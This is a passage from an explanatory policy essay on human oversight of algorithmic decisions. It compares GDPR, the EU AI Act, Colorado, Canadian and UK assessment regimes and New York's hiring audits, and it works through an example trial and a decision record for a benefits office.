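| Law | Manager reads the work, interviews and decides | Manager hires the top-ranked candidate unread |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably a human decision, unless it drew strongly on the score | Probably an automated decision |
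| EU AI Act, once in force | Covered, with oversight required | Covered, and the oversight is probably inadequate |
| United Kingdom | Probably a human decision | Probably automated, so safeguards apply |
| California | Outside the rules if the manager understands the score | Covered |
| Colorado | Presumed covered, but the employer can probably rebut | Covered |

### Are Colorado's rules in force?

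According to Staney, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final on 3 December 2026. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, companies have 60 days to correct a violation, and rejected candidates gain no new right to sue.

A court order also prevents enforcement for now. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the earlier AI law, and the US government joined the case on xAI's side. In April 2026, *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026), issued by a federal magistrate judge, barred the attorney general from starting any investigation or enforcement until the court rules on an injunction that xAI has yet to request. The order also applies to any replacement passed in the same legislative session, which includes the new law. It covers all violations up to 14 days after the ruling, so an employer that ignores the law in January may never face state action for it, even if xAI loses.

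xAI has 28 days from the "final adoption" of the rules to file its request. If that means the adoption on 19 November, the deadline is 17 December. If the rules must first become final, it is later.

### Objections from both sides

Business groups wanted a narrower presumption. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) criticised an October draft that presumed an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen the output and the decision matched it (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer will often reach the same conclusion as an accurate tool. Crenshaw also argued that the rule could discourage companies from paying for human review, since the state would presume influence anyway.

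The Dane County trial supports the objection about correlation, because the judge usually agreed with the risk score's recommendation even without seeing it. As Staney describes the adopted rule, the presumption no longer depends on the manager agreeing with the AI. This answers the objection but widens the presumption, which now applies even when the manager disagrees.

The second point is weaker, because companies that review properly can use their records to rebut the presumption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* had itself asked for objective signs of meaningful involvement, such as the authority to consider other information and to reject a recommendation. The adopted list contains similar signs and adds time for review, which is harder to provide only on paper. The Chamber also objected to the cost and wanted at least twelve months to comply after the final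 rules appeared.

Employers can also use disagreement with the AI as evidence of human review. An employer might encourage managers to reject a few recommendations where the choice hardly matters, just to build a record of disagreement. If managers can't tell good advice from bad, these extra overrides will make decisions worse.

Consumer groups think the rules are too lenient. EPIC, a privacy organisation, commented on the October draft with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". The rebuttal could let them do so if the state accepts standard forms on which managers declare that they had enough time and used their own judgment. Timestamps and notes written before the decision would be better evidence, because a company can produce a signed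 form for any decision, even one that nobody reviewed.

### Does requiring a reviewer make bad systems acceptable?

The laws described so far try to make human review more than a formality. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts this is the right goal. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

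He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. They are poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's advice, and neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this. As a result, he says, the policies can do harm by making governments comfortable with systems they should not use. An agency can answer complaints that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, blame shifts from the agency and the developer to that official.

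*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 judgment of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, illustrates the second step. A judge who had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program, sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its formula secret. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores if they received written warnings about the program's limits and did not treat the score as decisive. The judge's freedom to disagree with the score thus helped justify the use of a tool whose workings neither the judge nor the defendant could examine.

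Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision at all. If it planned to rely on human review, it would also need evidence that people can do this well, preferably from experiments that test the people and the system together. The public could then examine the agency's case, and a democratic body would have to approve it. If the evidence showed that reviewers could not catch the algorithm's errors, the agency could not cite human review as a reason to proceed.

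This would reverse the usual order, in which an agency buys a system and then looks for someone to oversee it. It also fits much of the evidence better than a rule requiring awareness. But it works less well for private companies such as insurers, because nobody votes on their software the way a city council can vote on a police department's. A regulator could approve systems instead, but it would need the staff to assess thousands of them. Similarly, Laux and Ruschemeier see testing each oversight arrangement under the AI Act as a possible gold standard, but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to have little interest in such a costly requirement.

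Institutional review could become a formality too. An agency might commission a favourable study, and a committee short of time might approve it as quickly as officials approve scores when they are tired. A system can also change after approval, so evidence about one version may not hold for the next.

Defenders of individual review can also argue that it has purposes besides catching errors, such as giving claimants someone to hear their side. Under Green's proposal, an agency could still keep a caseworker for this purpose, as long as it did not present the caseworker as protection against an inaccurate algorithm.

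Dane County shows how hard it would be to wait for evidence. It ran the kind of experiment Green wants, but expanded its use of the score before it had the results. Green's proposal would have required the county to wait, and then to justify using a score that had not clearly improved the judge's decisions.

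## How are these assessments recorded, and who reviews them?

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that a system and its human review work before relying on them. Someone has to record that evidence and someone else has to check it. An impact assessment describes and evaluates the whole system, usually before use, including its purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards. A decision record documents a single case, including the AI's output, what the reviewer saw and did, and why. An office might state in its impact assessment that caseworkers check every proposed refusal, but an outsider would need the decision records to find out whether they do.

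### What governments ask for

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support decisions about people's rights or benefits. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

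Departments must explain why they want to automate and must forecast how the system will perform against their targets. They make this forecast at the design stage and check it again before launch. They need to show documentary evidence only "upon request".

A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it makes an unknown danger count as a small one. Suppose full answers would give a system 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which is Level 3. If the department doesn't know the answers to questions worth six of those points, the score falls to just under 50%, which is Level 2. Reporting enough safeguards can also lower the system to Level 2, because a safeguard score of at least 80% cuts the risk score by 15%, in this case from 90 to 76.5.

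The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision only at Levels 3 and 4. It also required departments to monitor outcomes and publish information on how well each system met the programme's objectives. If the objective was to process applications faster, a department could presumably meet the publication requirement by reporting shorter queues. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and monitoring, and added more detailed questions to the assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

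In Britain, central government departments and many public bodies attached to them must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The records follow government guidance, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (ATRS, 2023), which has fields for the tool's benefits, the process it replaces, the alternatives considered, human review, staff training and appeals. One example is the Department for Work and Pensions' record on Universal Credit advances.

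The guidance illustrates these fields with a fictional council that uses an algorithm to assign secondary school places. The council lists four weeks' work saved for five full-time employees and a lower error rate as benefits, but doesn't give the error rate before or after it introduced the algorithm. It does count overrides and successful appeals. Writing a record takes about three to five hours once a team has the information, which is too little time to test the system as well as describe it.

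The EU's AI Act will require public bodies and some companies, such as banks that score borrowers, to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary checklist that an EU expert group published in 2020, includes a question about procedures to prevent overreliance. A team that has written a procedure can truthfully answer yes even if the procedure doesn't work.

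In an April 2025 memo, M-25-21, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to write an impact assessment. This is closer to requiring evidence, but agencies can support the expected benefit with qualitative analysis instead of measurements.

| Instrument | Evidence of benefit | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Expected performance against targets | Questions about audit trails, reasons and appeals |
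| UK's ATRS | A description | A description of review, training and appeals |
| EU's fundamental rights impact assessment | None required | A description of oversight |
| EU's ALTAI | None required | Questions about training and overreliance |
| US rules for high-impact AI | Tests before use, with metrics or qualitative analysis | Training, oversight and a way to intervene |

None of the five forms explicitly requires an organisation to compare people's decisions with and without the AI. The EDPS calls human oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. An organisation could therefore complete most of these forms without knowing whether its oversight was effective by that definition.

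### What a decision record needs

To judge a review afterwards, an auditor has to reconstruct what the reviewer could see and what they did with it. This table shows a useful record for a hypothetical housing support claim.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI output and version | Version 3.2 recommended refusal | Find every case a faulty version affected |
| What the screen showed | The recommendation and a one-page summary | Judge whether the reviewer could have noticed an error |
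| First judgment | Grant, entered before the recommendation appeared | See whether the AI changed the reviewer's mind |
| Final decision | Refuse | Compare it with the output |
| Time spent | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Spot reviews too short to be real |
| Other material opened | Bank statement, but not the covering letter | See what the reviewer left unread |
| Reason | Savings above the limit on the May statement | Check the reason against the file |
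| Later outcome | Reversed on appeal, because the money belonged to the claimant's mother | Tell good advice from bad |

The first judgment and the later outcome are the hardest fields to fill in, but an office needs both to calculate reliance rates. It also has to keep records of accepted outputs, because it cannot find the errors its staff let through if it logs only overrides.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and organisations to keep the logs for at least six months, but it doesn't require most of these fields. It requires logs to identify the people who verified a match only for remote biometric identification. Colorado's new rules give employers an incentive to record reviews, since they can use evidence of a real review to rebut the presumption that an AI influenced them.

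In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on those rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asks for records, made at the time of the review, of what the reviewer actually considered. Thornhill also distinguishes the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. A rejected job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer discloses that it counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can point out a job that the record omits.

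Detailed records have drawbacks, because a manager can use them to see how long each employee spent on each claim. Employees who think short reviews will count against them can leave a file open while they do something else, and those who fear being seen as slow will hurry. The office could let only auditors see individual times, but employees would have to trust it to follow that rule.

The reason field is also easy to fill in without thinking. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, describe complaints from immigration lawyers and advocates that Canadian visa officers sometimes relied on summaries from Chinook, a spreadsheet tool, and refused people with standard templates and generic reasons. The immigration department says that Chinook is not AI and does not make decisions. Even a sincere reason can be incomplete, as when the analysts in Anthropic's farming experiment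 repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. A reason that cites a particular document is better, because an auditor can check whether the document supports the decision.

Finally, keeping a full copy of what was on the screen puts details of a claimant's finances and health in another database. The office can reduce the privacy risk by storing links to fixed versions of documents, restricting access and setting a deletion date. The fictional British council keeps identifiable data for four years and then anonymises it. An office that deleted its records after six months could not re-examine a case that a tribunal reversed after a year.

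### A worked assessment for a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 housing claims a month and wants an AI to recommend whether to grant or refuse each one. Caseworkers would still make every decision. The supplier promises that the system "supports better decisions", which is too vague to disprove, so the office writes an assessment that could be proved wrong by the results.

| Part | Entry |
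|---|---|
| Claim | Caseworkers who see the AI's recommendation wrongly refuse fewer eligible people, without wrongly approving many more ineligible ones |
| Evidence | A four-month trial of 4,000 claims, in which a random draw determines whether the caseworker sees the recommendation |
| Threshold, set in advance | A statistically significant fall in wrongful refusals, and a 95% confidence interval that rules out a rise of more than two percentage points in wrongful approvals |
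| Reviewer | An internal audit team that does not report to the benefits manager, and an outside statistician |
| Next review | 1 September 2027, six months after launch |
| Trigger for suspension | At least 30 wrongful refusals in a monthly check of 150 |

Senior officers decide all 4,000 claims again, without knowing which caseworkers saw the AI's advice, and the office corrects any mistakes they find. This largely avoids the selective labels problem that makes bail decisions hard to study, because an officer can usually tell from the file whether a refused claimant was entitled to the money. The senior officers can be wrong too, so two of them should independently decide some of the same claims to show how often they disagree.

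In this example, each group has 2,000 claims. Caseworkers without the AI wrongly refuse 120 people (6%), and those with it wrongly refuse 80 (4%). This is a fall of two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 3.3. Wrongful approvals rise from 80 to 90, or half a percentage point, and the upper limit of the confidence interval is a rise of about 1.8 points. The system therefore meets both thresholds.

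If senior officers take half an hour to decide each claim again, they will spend 2,000 hours collecting the evidence, more than a year's work for one person. A small office could share a trial with others that use the same system, but its own caseworkers might respond to the AI differently.

The office can also use the trial to choose a trigger for suspension. Caseworkers with the AI refused 600 claims, 80 of them wrongly, so a monthly check of 150 refusals should find about 20 mistakes. If the share of refusals that are wrong stays the same, the check will find 30 or more mistakes less than 2% of the time. If that share doubles, it will find at least 30 about 98% of the time.

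The monthly check is less good at detecting a gradual decline. Caseworkers without the AI refused 640 claims, 120 of them wrongly, or about 19%. If the proportion with the AI gradually rose to that level, most of its benefit would be gone, but only about four monthly checks in ten would reach 30. The office should therefore also add up the results over several months. It must also keep enough caseworkers who can decide claims without the AI, or managers will be reluctant to suspend the system even when the figures justify it.

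### Who checks in Canada and Britain?

Canadian departments must arrange a peer review for systems at impact levels 2 to 4, and they choose the reviewers themselves, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The 2023 directive allowed them to hire a contractor with relevant expertise. A reviewer chosen by the department may be competent and honest, but has less reason to raise objections than one chosen by somebody else.

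Das, Ahmed and colleagues studied the assessment and peer review of a system that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas. The system finds some applicants eligible automatically, but officers decide all refusals and make the final decision on every application. Officers do not see the system's analysis or the rules it uses. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the system, praised its decision-tree model for transparency and endorsed retraining the model every three months. But the reviewers looked mainly at the modelling, not at how officers made decisions.

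An officer who receives a file without an automatic finding of eligibility might infer that something is wrong with it, even without seeing the analysis. The DWP mixes random low-risk requests into its caseworkers' files to weaken this inference. A review of the model alone could not show whether Canadian officers were making such inferences.

The visa assessment also gives outsiders little to check. Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long answer, and many documents on topics such as bias testing and overrides were not public. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) similarly criticised an earlier Canadian assessment for yes-or-no questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", which left no room to explain the answer.

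The immigration department rated the visa system's effect on rights and freedoms as little to none. Das, Ahmed and colleagues compared this rating with what applicants wrote on Reddit. One person was pregnant and wanted their parents, who had already been refused visas, to come and help, but feared that another refusal would harm their future chances. Posts like this suggest that applicants would have rated the stakes differently if the department had asked them, though they don't show that the system caused any refusal or delay.

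Members of the public can also look for systems in official registers, such as the AI Register that the Canadian government first published in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems on it and found that entries often described efficiency gains but rarely explained how staff learned to interpret outputs or recognise failures. One border-security system searches 28 banks of personal data and flags possible matches, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review them. Chinook does not appear in the register under that name.

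Few of the entries mentioned a completed impact assessment. Das, Tessono and colleagues also cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment. Many government tools, such as translation software, don't need one because they don't make or support decisions about individuals, so the 4% is not a compliance rate. But an outsider can't easily tell which of the missing assessments the government should have published.

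Britain has published 125 ATRS records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. By the end of 2025, these covered every relevant tool that government departments had identified as of March that year. Any tool a department overlooked would have no record. New York City has the same weakness because it relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to a state audit described by City & State New York (2026). British departments may also withhold some details, such as those that would help people cheat a fraud check, but the guidance recommends redacting those fields rather than publishing nothing.

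### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tried to make private employers publish the results of bias audits. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The auditor compares how often each tool selects people of each sex and racial group. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

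*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18 and notices from 13. The others had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and the law covers a tool only if it plays the predominant role in the decision. Employers can therefore avoid being covered by having human managers play that role, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers decide for themselves whether they are covered.

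The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Most showed no disparity large enough to breach the usual rule of thumb, but Consumer Reports' *New Research* says the researchers suspected that employers with worse results kept them private. An employer might reasonably think that a fine for publishing nothing would cost less than a discrimination lawsuit based on its own audit. The law also doesn't require an employer to act on a disparity it has published.

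Even a perfect audit of the tool might miss unequal treatment later in the hiring process. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules do not settle whether the auditor must test the tool alone or the whole process. Suppose a tool recommends 40 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, and managers then interview all 40 men but only 28 of the women. An audit of the tool would find equal rates. An audit of the whole process would find that women's chances of an interview were 70% of men's, below the 80% rule of thumb. Neither audit would show whether the AI helped the employer hire better people.

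The New York State Comptroller audited the city agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state auditors found 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the agency had found only one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive in general, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns businesses to expect this to continue. However, the agency may not check hiring tools more often as a result.

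Courts can compel an organisation to hand over records that it would never publish, but only after somebody sues, and often late. In the nH Predict lawsuit, Gene Lokken was injured in 2022, but the court did not order UnitedHealth to hand over its staff records until 2026. A court order also cannot recover what reviewers saw if the organisation never recorded it.

### What should reopen an assessment?

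A scheduled review doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but a system can change the day after the review. Canadian departments must therefore update their assessments both on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. A significant modification calls for a new assessment and perhaps new privacy and security checks, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

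A new model version should at least prompt a test, even if the supplier calls it a minor update. The benefits office could run 500 stored claims through the old and new versions. Suppose both recommend refusing 150 claims but they disagree about 60. The refusal rate would be the same, so officers should examine those 60. If the new version also explains its recommendations differently, the office needs to test caseworkers again, because they may find its mistakes harder to spot. Contracts should require suppliers to announce updates, or the office may not know it has a new version.

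A rise or fall in the override rate is a reason to investigate, but the rate alone cannot show whether the AI, the claims or the review has changed. Senior officers can find out by deciding a random sample of claims again, including some where caseworkers accepted the AI's answer and some where they overrode it. The problem is the review if the AI makes as many mistakes as before but caseworkers are letting more of them through.

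Missed seeded errors are more direct evidence of poor review. If the office plants 20 errors a quarter and reviewers go from catching 16 to catching 12, the drop could easily be chance, but a drop to eight would be much harder to explain by chance.

Complaints are a poor measure of how common errors are, because many people never complain, but they can reveal an error nobody thought to test for. Suppose three self-employed claimants complain that the office refused them because the AI treated their businesses' total sales as personal income. Three complaints out of thousands of claims would hardly affect any average. But if the office has kept proper records of its decisions, it could find every self-employed person it refused while using the same version of the AI, and correct the wrongful refusals of people who never complained.
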